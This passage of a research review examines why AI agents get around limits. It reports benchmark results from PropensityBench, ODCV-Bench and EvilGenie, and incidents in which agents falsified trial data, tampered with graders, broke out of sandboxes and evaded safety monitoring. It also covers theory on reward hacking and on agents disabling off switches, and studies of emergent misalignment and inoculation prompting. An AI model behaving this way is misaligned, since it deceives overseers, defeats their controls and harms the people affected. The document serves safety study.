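| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models tested | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

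Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved almost identically without pressure, but under full pressure Gemini misused the tool about six times as often as Claude. A test without pressure would not have shown this difference. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date.

The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the effect of pressure. An agent had at most 12 turns before the first message and up to 156 in a full run, and the safe tool kept failing throughout. Some of the increase may therefore come from extra opportunities and repeated failure. In many models, misuse came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages did have an effect. But when an agent gave up, the researchers sent it the next message, so a model that often gave up had little chance to misuse a tool at any other time. GPT-4o, for example, gave up at 52 percent of pressure levels, and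 more than 90 percent of its misuse came immediately after a message.

Models misused the forbidden tool more often when it had a harmless name, even though its function and the warnings stayed the same. In one scenario, the researchers replaced a name about forcing higher privileges with one about enabling direct access to logs. Renaming raised the misuse rate by about 17 percentage points on average, and o4-mini's rate nearly quadrupled. Some models seem to have avoided alarming words more than they followed the rule. In the real incidents, the agent usually had no warning label and often no written rule.

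*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* describes ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios about performance targets. Each scenario gives an agent a role, a set of ethical or legal rules and a task whose success depends on a number, such as how many patients it recruits. One version of the prompt requires the agent to reach the target, while the other only mentions that good things will follow if it does. Four models score each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a deliberate violation.

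Among the 473 pairs of runs with valid results, agents committed violations in 34 percent of the runs with a demand (159) and 29 percent of the runs with only an incentive (139). GPT-5.5 committed slightly more violations with the incentive than with the demand. A manager who avoids ordering an agent to hit a number may therefore prevent few violations if the agent still has an incentive to hit it. But ODCV-Bench has no version without a target, so it cannot show how many of the violations the target caused.

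The setting sometimes made far more difference than the pressure. In two scenarios, an agent had to check whether experimental results met a statistical threshold and then write a report. The agents falsified or manipulated the results in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal article, and in 4.5 percent when preparing a grant application. The developers suggest that the models may associate the two situations with different risks and responsibilities. That would fit the idea that agents break limits more readily when doing so seems to have no consequences. However, with twelve models and two prompts, there were at most 24 runs per scenario, and small differences between the files could also have mattered.

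### Reasons for ignoring the limit

One ODCV-Bench scenario shows how an agent can rationalize breaking a rule. The agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. Its records contained 30 eligible patients and 25 whose laboratory result was 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote all 25 results with lower ones on the grounds that they "might be data entry errors". Nothing in the records suggested an error, but the original results kept the agent from meeting its target.

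Mythos 5 did something similar when it decided that the real internet was a simulation, as did the sorting models when they called the time limit a mistake. Sehwag and colleagues had a model classify the reasons that agents gave for using a forbidden tool. The most common reason was that the task required it. Other agents cited the pressure they were under or argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, and a few claimed to be acting for the good of the whole organisation.

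Ignorance of the rule explains very little of this. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they could use the forbidden tools, they answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time on average. In ODCV-Bench, each of the eleven models that had committed violations later judged its own runs in a separate role. Seven of them recognised at least 82 percent of their violations as unethical.

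Experiments on Mythos 5 suggest that the excuses do not cause the behaviour. When AISI and Anthropic weakened the model's excuse that its targets were not real, it carried on about as often as before. The written excuses may instead be a sign that an agent is already committed to a course of action. If so, they would be useful to a monitor, even though correcting them may not stop the agent.

### Evidence against a single pattern

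An impossible task and an available shortcut are not enough to produce this behaviour, since many agents that meet both do not cheat. Llama 4 Maverick cheated on only two of the twelve impossible sorting tasks. In ODCV-Bench, agents followed the rules in both versions of the scenario in 284 of the 473 pairs. In *PropensityBench*, even under full pressure and with a safe tool that never worked, the average model avoided the forbidden tool in just over half of its runs.

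Agents also overstep when they could complete the task honestly. In three of *EvilGenie*'s sound problems, Claude Code hardcoded answers to only a few of the checks, and in many such runs it then went back to looking for a proper solution. Gemini once rewrote the testing program, removing its time limit among other things, although its solution was correct and would have passed anyway. In five of the sound problems, Gemini deleted the testing program after passing. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to tidy up its own test files and was not trying to cheat.

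Laziness, or something like it, may explain other cases. Claude Code submitted what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution to 20.7 percent of the sound problems, compared with 0.7 percent for Codex and none for Gemini. Such a solution might solve small inputs correctly but return zero for all large ones, because zero is usually right. The researchers do not count this as reward hacking, since it could be an honest best effort, but it does pass off an incomplete solution as a complete one. Three of the heuristic solutions passed even the researchers' hidden checks.

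The differences between models are just as hard to fit into one pattern, because the models rank differently from test to test. In *PropensityBench*, o3 had the lowest misuse of any model under full pressure. Yet METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 30 percent of its RE-Bench runs, and instructions not to cheat barely helped. The model may have learned to avoid tools with dangerous names but not to avoid tampering with a grader.

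Claude Opus 4.7 is an even clearer example. It was the only one of the twelve models in ODCV-Bench to commit no violations, in 80 runs. But it was also the model that read private chats at a real company, and in Anthropic's simulations of ordinary technical work it tried to leave its sandbox 48 percent of the time. The rules in ODCV-Bench are clear, and most violations look like fraud. The limits that Opus 4.7 crossed elsewhere often had to be inferred or looked like technical obstacles. A good score on one kind of limit is therefore little evidence of how a model will treat the other.

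Newer models are not reliably better either. ODCV-Bench compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The two clearest changes were increases, from 40.0 to 62.8 percent for Grok and from 6.3 to 21.2 percent for GPT. Gabor and colleagues found no overall trend over time, although Anthropic's reasoning models improved. They warn that newer models solve more of the test's problems honestly, so they may now cheat on harder tasks instead, which the test does not include.

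The evidence fits several related habits better than one general tendency to break rules. A model may have some of these habits and not others. Many of them are more likely when the task is impossible, and some are less likely when the model has an acceptable way to stop. The size of both effects depends heavily on the model and the kind of limit.

### How cases come to light

The known cases are not a representative sample of what agents do. Most of the serious incidents come from cybersecurity tests in which a developer had switched off the usual filters and told a model to hack something. Those conditions are dangerous, but they are also where people looked hardest. Anthropic, for example, began its search with its cybersecurity tests because of OpenAI's announcement. Its wider search found nothing else as severe, which is some evidence that serious incidents really are concentrated in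 hacking tests, though a Claude model did most of the searching.

Companies that search their records and publish the results also end up with more known incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the cases in the table, but their newest models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's comparison. A company with no published incidents may have safer agents, or it may keep fewer records and have less interest in reading them.

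How investigators search affects which features seem common. METR found many of o3's tricks by looking for abnormally high scores, so it was more likely to catch cheating that raised scores a lot. Investigators who read the chain of thought will find agents that discuss a rule before breaking it, but they can more easily miss agents that break the same rule without mentioning it. The share of rule-breaking agents that know they are breaking a rule could therefore look higher than it is.

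Even a complete list of incidents could not show how much a feature matters without information about the runs that had no incidents. The 93 percent figure for ExploitGym is informative only because OpenAI also reported that unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test. If they had made up 93 percent of the test, the figure would not suggest that being unsolved mattered. For most of the other cases, nobody has published a comparable number.

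Controlled tests do count the runs in which nothing goes wrong, but their designers choose situations that tempt the agent. In *PropensityBench*, the safe tool never works, unlike most tools at a real company. *ODCV-Bench* deliberately leaves loopholes in some scenarios, such as a check that a safety log exists but not that its contents are genuine. It warns against treating its results as rates for real deployments, and it relies entirely on models to judge the runs.

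Cases in which an agent behaved well are the most likely to go unrecorded. Nobody writes an incident report when an agent finds an account empty, says so and stops, even though that is the correct way to handle an impossible task.

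## Why would a system go around a limit that slows it down?

An agent that stops when it finds an account empty usually earns no score for stopping. When going around the limit would score higher, training favours doing so, even if the agent never calculates which option scores best.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose an agent gets 100 points for a finished result and loses 1 point for each minute of work. The task includes a required check, such as waiting for somebody's approval. With the check, the task takes 40 minutes and succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the agent averages 90 − 40 = 50 points. Without the check, the task takes 10 minutes and succeeds just as often, so the agent averages 90 − 10 = 80 points, minus the expected penalty for skipping the check. The agent therefore averages more points by skipping the check if the expected penalty is less than 30.

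The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. If the developer detects one in ten skipped checks, the penalty must exceed 300, three times the value of the result, to deter skipping. If the developer detects half of them, a penalty of 60 is enough. Often the only penalty is that a detected cheat scores nothing. In this example, the agent then loses 90 on average, so the developer would have to detect more than a third of the skipped checks.

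The incentive to skip the check is much larger when the intended route is impossible and giving up is worth 0. Skipping is still worth 80, so the expected penalty must exceed 80 to remove the incentive. With 10 percent detection, the penalty itself must exceed 800. A penalty of 500 would remove the incentive on ordinary tasks but not on impossible ones. This fits the sorting experiment, in which no model cheated until the time limit became impossible to meet.

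The developer can also raise the reward for stopping. If an honest report that the task is impossible earned 40, skipping the check would gain only 40, and a penalty of 400 would be enough. But if the report earned more than 50, an agent would do better to declare every task impossible than to do an ordinary one properly.

The example assumes that the check does not help the agent succeed. If skipping it cut the success rate to 60 percent, the shortcut would be worth 60 − 10 = 50 and the incentive would disappear. An agent is therefore most likely to go around limits that mainly protect others, such as customers whose records are in a database or other teams that share a disk.

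### The price of a limit

Researchers usually model tasks like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each possible next situation, and a reward at every step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, such as the number of skipped checks, and puts a bound on its average. Let *S*(π) again be the average score that a policy π collects, *C*(π) its average cost, and *d* the highest average cost allowed. The problem is then to

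maximise *S*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the bound into a charge, using an expression called the Lagrangian:

*L*(π, λ) = *S*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the amount subtracted from *L* for each unit of cost. A solver looks for the policy with the highest *L*, raises λ if that policy's cost exceeds the bound, and lowers λ if the cost is well below it.

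In the example, let *q* be the share of tasks in which the agent skips the check. The score is 50 + 30*q* and the limit requires *q* to be at most *d*, so *L* = 50 + 30*q* − λ(*q* − *d*). If λ is below 30, *L* rises with *q* and the best policy always skips the check, while if λ is above 30, the best policy never skips it. The balancing value of λ, 30, equals the expected penalty in the arithmetic above. It also measures the output lost to the limit, since allowing one more skipped check per hundred tasks would raise the average score by 0.3.

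A limit needs no penalty if obeying it doesn't lower the score, because the system gains nothing by breaking it. But a limit also has no penalty if the developer leaves it out of the training objective. Training then maximises *S*(π) alone, so it favours a policy that scores 80 over one that scores 50. Writing the rule into the instructions doesn't change this unless breaking the rule lowers the score. The model may still obey because other training has taught it to follow instructions, but the reward for this task pushes against that habit.

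*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a simulated robot that had to cross an island without touching the water. At every step, the robot received its distance from the water. It was supposed to keep that number above zero even while learning, but the number had no effect on its reward. Two learning algorithms found their way to the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times first. Neither algorithm had any way of handling the constraint, which, the researchers write, "just gets ignored".

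A technical barrier can work without a penalty because getting past it takes time. If the shortcut in the example took *t* minutes, it would be worth 90 − *t*, so it would be worthwhile on an ordinary task only if it took less than 40 minutes, but on an impossible task it would be worthwhile up to 90 minutes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often had impossible tasks, and some had budgets large enough to run for days, so the time required did little to discourage them.

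### Why some learning rules resist interruption

Stopping an agent partway through a task takes away the reward it would have earned from the rest. An off switch, like a required check, is therefore a limit that reduces the agent's reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If those trips earn nothing, the outdoor job earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner cares more about the boxes outside. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it for the same reason.

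Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic rules, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the old estimate towards a new target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over all actions *a*′
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that the robot actually took next

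Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a person overrides the robot's next action and makes it stand still. Sarsa includes the low value of standing still in its target, so it lowers the estimated value of whatever led to the interruption. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, even if the robot was prevented from taking it, so the interruption does not lower the estimate. In the long run, Q-learning acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong call this property safe interruptibility. They proved that Q-learning has it and Sarsa does not, but that Sarsa gains it if the target uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one it was forced to take.

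The proof assumes that the interruption overrides the robot's action, rather than appearing to the robot as an event in the world like rain. It also assumes that interruptions leave the robot enough freedom to keep exploring. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether the same repair is easy for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values. This gap is significant because developers often train language models with such methods.

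Leike and colleagues tested interruption on another small grid, where reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. The direct path crosses a tile that, half the time, freezes the agent until the end of a 100-step run. A button off the path disables the tile. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct path takes 8 steps and the detour by the button takes 12, so an agent that isn't frozen scores 42 on the direct path and 38 on the detour. A frozen agent scores −100, which brings the average for the direct path down to −29, 67 points below the detour's score. A2C, a policy-search algorithm, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

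*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this difference depends on whether the quantity an algorithm optimises includes the effect of the override. The usual explanation, from Leike and colleagues, was that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about the best possible one, as Q-learning does. But the repaired version of Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa, still learns about its own policy and leaves the button alone.

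The paper compares four algorithms in three settings. One was the off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. In the third, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one with a higher reward, and both had a flaw it could exploit for extra reward. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its behaviour and stopped it if it exploited the flaw in the simulation.

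| Learning rule | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Picks the real task, exploits the flaw in both, and the supervisor stops it |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | The same |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Picks the simulated task, where nobody intervenes, and exploits the flaw |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task |

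The algorithms that ignored interruptions left the off switch alone, but they also failed to learn that whisky would spoil their later moves. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, earned the most under the supervisor by passing the check and then cheating. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable even though they earned less, because they made the flaw in the reward obvious.

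Training a language model on the final score of each whole attempt is probably closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning in this respect, because the score includes the effects of every interruption and check. If so, a model trained this way would not be safely interruptible by default.

### Language models on the same grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the nine original gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models from 2025. Each model received the grid as characters and chose a direction at each of up to 50 steps. Each environment has a visible reward, which a learning algorithm would receive, and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. The table gives average scores for three of the environments.

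| Model | Absent supervisor, visible / hidden | Off switch, visible / hidden | Boat race, visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −46.6 / −45.9 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | −33.4 / −17.8 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | −1.6 / 41.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

In the absent-supervisor grid, a shortcut crosses a tile that reduces the agent's visible reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. In the boat race, a simplified version of CoastRunners, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth onto one rewarded tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

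The prompts did not tell the models what the goal was, what earned reward or which tiles were forbidden, so Çağatan and Zhao overstate these results when they present them as reward hacking that appears without any special training. A model that crosses a penalised tile without knowing about the penalty has not put its score ahead of a limit. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told, so some of the failure was a lack of skill.

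The off-switch result shows that a model can score well because it misunderstands its environment. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got nearly the highest possible hidden score because it did not avoid the interruption tile, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an object to collect. After the tile froze it, the model concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

The stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. Before training, all four scored very badly on both the visible and hidden rewards, and the visible reward was not consistently higher. After training on the absent-supervisor grid, the largest model had a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In the boat race, the two largest models reached a visible reward of about 22 by going back and forth, but their hidden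 reward was near 0. Because of the expense, the researchers stopped the largest model's runs on these two grids before its scores had fully settled.

The models' early competence seems to have been part of the problem. They found a rewarding shortcut at once, training reinforced it, and they never tried the better route often enough to learn it. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. A longer record of past moves did not help, and neither did a training method that assigned credit to individual steps. The boat-race loop did not earn an especially high visible reward, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned about 24 by completing laps on the same track.

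In the island grid, a penalty for each step led the smaller models to learn to walk into the water. Each step subtracts 1 point, so an agent that wanders for 50 steps loses 50 points, while one that falls in after three steps loses about 3. A model that can't yet find the goal therefore scores better by ending the run quickly. The designers meant the penalty to encourage speed, but for these models it outweighed the danger the grid was supposed to test.

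### Why a safe proxy is so rare

A developer wants a result obtained within the limit, so a score that leaves out the limit is a proxy for what the developer wants. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any such proxy is hackable if the agent may use any policy, meaning that some change in policy will raise the score but lower the true reward.

A policy's average reward is a weighted sum, in which each weight is how often the policy takes a particular action in a particular situation. An agent that can choose its actions at random can adjust these weights by tiny amounts in any direction. If two slopes are laid over the same map, some path goes up one and down the other unless they face exactly the same way. Similarly, unless the proxy and the true reward increase in exactly the same direction, some small adjustment to the weights raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Restricting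 the agent to policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because there is still room for small adjustments among them.

The result is less bleak if the agent has only a fixed list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice between combinations raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic can be hacked, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true reward 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true reward 2). They argued that for any finite list, some useful proxy is unhackable without ranking everything as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this claim needs one more condition, which excludes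 lists whose weights all lie along a single line, but the correction is minor.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent reward hacking by restricting the possible policies or by limiting optimisation. A working technical barrier does the first by removing particular bad policies. But an agent that can still mix the remaining actions freely has infinitely many policies left, so the proxy will usually remain hackable in some other way.

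The theorem counts any reversal, however small or unlikely, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as starting from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the reference policy. In the worked example, suppose the reference policy is to carry out the check, which is worth 50. If skipping the check does 20 worth of harm that the score leaves out, skipping it has a true value of 60, and maximising the score is not hacking by this definition. If the harm is 40, skipping it has a true value of 40, and maximising the score is hacking. The result depends on the size of the harm, as does a developer's decision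 about what a limit is worth.

### Goals that favour removing obstacles

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that a system could behave harmfully even if its goal was harmless, whereas the theorems concern a mistake in the reward. Such a system chooses the actions that best advance its goal. Resources help with nearly any goal, and so does staying in operation, because a system that is switched off achieves nothing. Omohundro concluded that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it.

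The argument also applies to guardrails. A blocked connection, a small budget or a compulsory wait makes nearly every task harder, so an agent with almost any task has some reason to remove it. This may help explain why agents in the Hugging Face attack collected logins and administrator rights, which earned no score in themselves. The argument doesn't require an agent to have a long-term goal, since a password can be useful even for a task that takes one afternoon.

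Skalse and colleagues support this idea by citing a 2021 proof by Alex Turner and others that optimal policies tend to seek power under most reward functions. But "most" refers to the range of possible reward functions, and developers do not choose among them at random. A system whose goal gives enough weight to a limit has no reason to remove it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that even an idealised agent, one that learns to act optimally in any predictable, computable environment, can be safely interruptible. Intelligence therefore does not inevitably lead a system to resist shutdown, though preventing such resistance may take deliberate design.

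### The objection that models don't calculate reward

Turner later objected to treating trained models as reward seekers in an influential 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would have to prefer the reward signal to the pizza. Turner argues that common training methods do not generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the finished model need not represent reward at all. Most tests of a finished model offer no reward to collect, as METR pointed out about its own tests.

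Turner's essay covers only methods that adjust a policy directly from past rewards, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, notes that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Langlois and Everitt's results support a narrower version of Turner's point, since Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept using a strategy that the supervisor always stopped, although strategies with higher reward were available.

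Incentives can shape a model's behaviour through training even if the model never reasons about them. When a model skips a check during training and scores 80 instead of 50, the training procedure makes skipping more likely, whether or not the model has compared the two scores. Ofria's digital organisms could not make such a comparison, but they still evolved to get past his test.

The precise thresholds no longer hold, because a model that has acquired a habit of skipping checks won't necessarily stop when an operator announces a penalty of 301. It may also skip a check when this gains nothing, as when Gemini rewrote a testing program that its correct solution would have passed. And training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a shortcut that would earn more reward has no effect if no model finds it. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real training runs build such habits.

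Models do sometimes reason about their score, which the objection does not rule out. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer checked only final outputs and then used a different AI model from the one it had been told to use. The agents on ExploitGym spent days planning around an imagined grader. *ImpossibleBench* comes close to Turner's test, because an agent that follows the instructions there fails the automated checks. GPT-5 usually passed the checks instead of following the instructions in the altered software-bug tasks, as a reward optimizer would, but it rarely did so in the short programming problems. A reliable reward optimizer would be far more consistent.

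## How does training strengthen or weaken the habit?

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched millions of its models' attempts at training and test tasks for earlier signs of the same behaviour. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going around limits, and that agents did so more often as training went on. Records like these can't prove that the rewards caused the increase. Better evidence comes from developers who trained models with and without a shortcut, or deliberately trained one to cheat.

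### Rewarded shortcuts at OpenAI

OpenAI's search found the agent that copied a hidden software library instead of rebuilding it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent briefly wondered in its chain of thought whether this was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." An exact copy gives the right outputs, so the agent received a high reward.

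The agent that used administrator rights to change a post's update time also earned a reward. Both agents delivered the result the task asked for, and training then strengthened everything that had led to it, including the break-in.

OpenAI found that probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files or scoring code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, especially when an expected tool or connection did not work. The overall rate of forbidden communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Counting incidents alone would not have revealed this rise. OpenAI thinks the forbidden communication grew out of legitimate training that rewarded agents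 for working together.

One would expect these trends if rewards built the habit. But the models were also becoming more capable, and a more capable agent can find more ways around a limit. OpenAI reports no comparison run in which the shortcuts earned no reward.

### Training with and without a block

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. The Qwen Team trained a coding agent on real software bugs from GitHub. Such bugs have usually been fixed already, so the answer is in the project's later history. Before training, the team removed that history and the links to the online copy. Later in training, agents began to fetch the answers anyway. Some reconnected their copy of the project to GitHub, while others downloaded the history again or used general download tools.

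Agents needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so instead of cutting off access, the team added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code repository and a word associated with network access. The rule also tells the agent that the action is prohibited. The report plots SWE-bench Verified scores during training with and without the rule. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the answers as it became more capable. With it, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team takes as a sign that the agent had learned to work through longer problems.

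The scores can't show which agent was the better programmer, because an agent that fetches answers gets credit for work it didn't do. Team members who read transcripts from the run with the rule found that the rule had effectively eliminated the cheating. They don't report how that agent behaves when nothing blocks cheating, so it may still be willing to cheat.

*Maco-RL* (2026) describes the same problem in another project. Its agents took fixes from the project history and copied finished code from leftover folders. One agent copied the code it was supposed to write, then did some honest work to make it run. The developers deleted the leftover copies and the project history that revealed the fixes. They also protected the test files and restored the originals so an agent's edits could not affect its score.

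If developers leave a shortcut in one training task, the model may also learn to hack other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained small models on a single hackable task and then tested them on HumanEval, a different set of short programming problems. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on HumanEval was about 3 percent after a first stage of training on written examples and 17 percent after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 3 percent before any of this training to 38 percent after both stages.

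### From cheating to sabotage

*Countdown-Code* shows that hacking on one task can lead to hacking on another. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) looks for wider effects. The researchers gave a model knowledge of reward hacking methods through specially written documents or its prompt, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to hack the tasks. It also began to do things the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage the code of a safety research project.

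Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds in unrelated situations. Ordinary safety training only partly fixed the problem. After training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

In a related experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments, each with a task, its software and a grader. Models had hacked some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had judged the rest hackable. Anthropic then tested the model in simulations that borrowed details from the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring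 to cheat.

Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that the training caused the difference, since little else had changed. It is weaker evidence of how much hackable tasks contributed to the real incidents at Anthropic, because all 80 environments were hackable and another model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic treats that link as a hypothesis and says that cheating in training is not the only cause.

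An episode from February 2026 suggests that habits can spread quickly even in a normal training run. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

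### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

One explanation for the spread is that rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens a general readiness to do forbidden things. If so, the spread should shrink when cheating is allowed. Inoculation prompting applies this idea by adding an instruction during training that says the hack is acceptable. The developer removes the instruction before people use the model.

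MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced the broader misalignment even though the model still learned to hack. The result is useful evidence about what causes the misalignment, because the actions and rewards were the same and only their stated meaning had changed. Inoculation also gives developers some protection against shortcuts they haven't found.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the broader misalignment can also survive. They mostly trained models to imitate example answers, a simpler method than reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. The model appeared well behaved without that prompt, but a harmless prompt describing it as "maximally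 truth-seeking" brought back misaligned answers. The harmless prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained to write secure code.

Even a prompt that meant the opposite of the one used in training could trigger the trained behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, with an inoculation prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then asked the model its name in a format it had seen during training. Models trained without the inoculation prompt answered "Hitler" 31 percent of the time. Most of the models trained with it almost never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the training prompt. Some also did so when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation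 prompt worked much better.

Anthropic's training differs from these experiments in two ways that seem to help. Its models learn from their own answers during reinforcement learning, instead of another model's, and they write out their reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using the model's own answers cut misalignment from 21.6 to 11.6 percent under the original training prompt and removed it under harmless and opposite prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved, but Qwen3-32B did not. Including the reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The study did not use reinforcement learning on hackable tasks, so the size of the gap in Anthropic's models is unknown.

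Mixing in good examples, a more obvious remedy, has the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers written as code, the rate was 22.3 percent. So a developer who finds a few bad environments among many good ones can't assume that the good ones have cancelled them out.

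Testers would need to try prompts that resemble the training conditions, and they may be able to predict which ones will bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it produces internal activity in the model closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt.

### Repairing tasks and offering a way out

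Removing the bad environments would avoid these complications. Anthropic says that environments that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute far more than their share of misaligned behaviour. By spring 2026 it was building environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, putting them back only after they were repaired. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

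OpenAI also says that, at the scale of its training, it can't easily ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution, though it tries to repair faulty tasks. Agents will therefore continue to meet some impossible tasks, and what they learn from them depends on whether they have an acceptable alternative to cheating.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested such an alternative on eight models from five families. The agents made five attempts at each of the nine *EvilGenie* problems that have faulty checks. Some agents had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority. Some had a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or storing the expected answers. Others had both, neither, or only a brief instruction not to cheat.

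| What the agents had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
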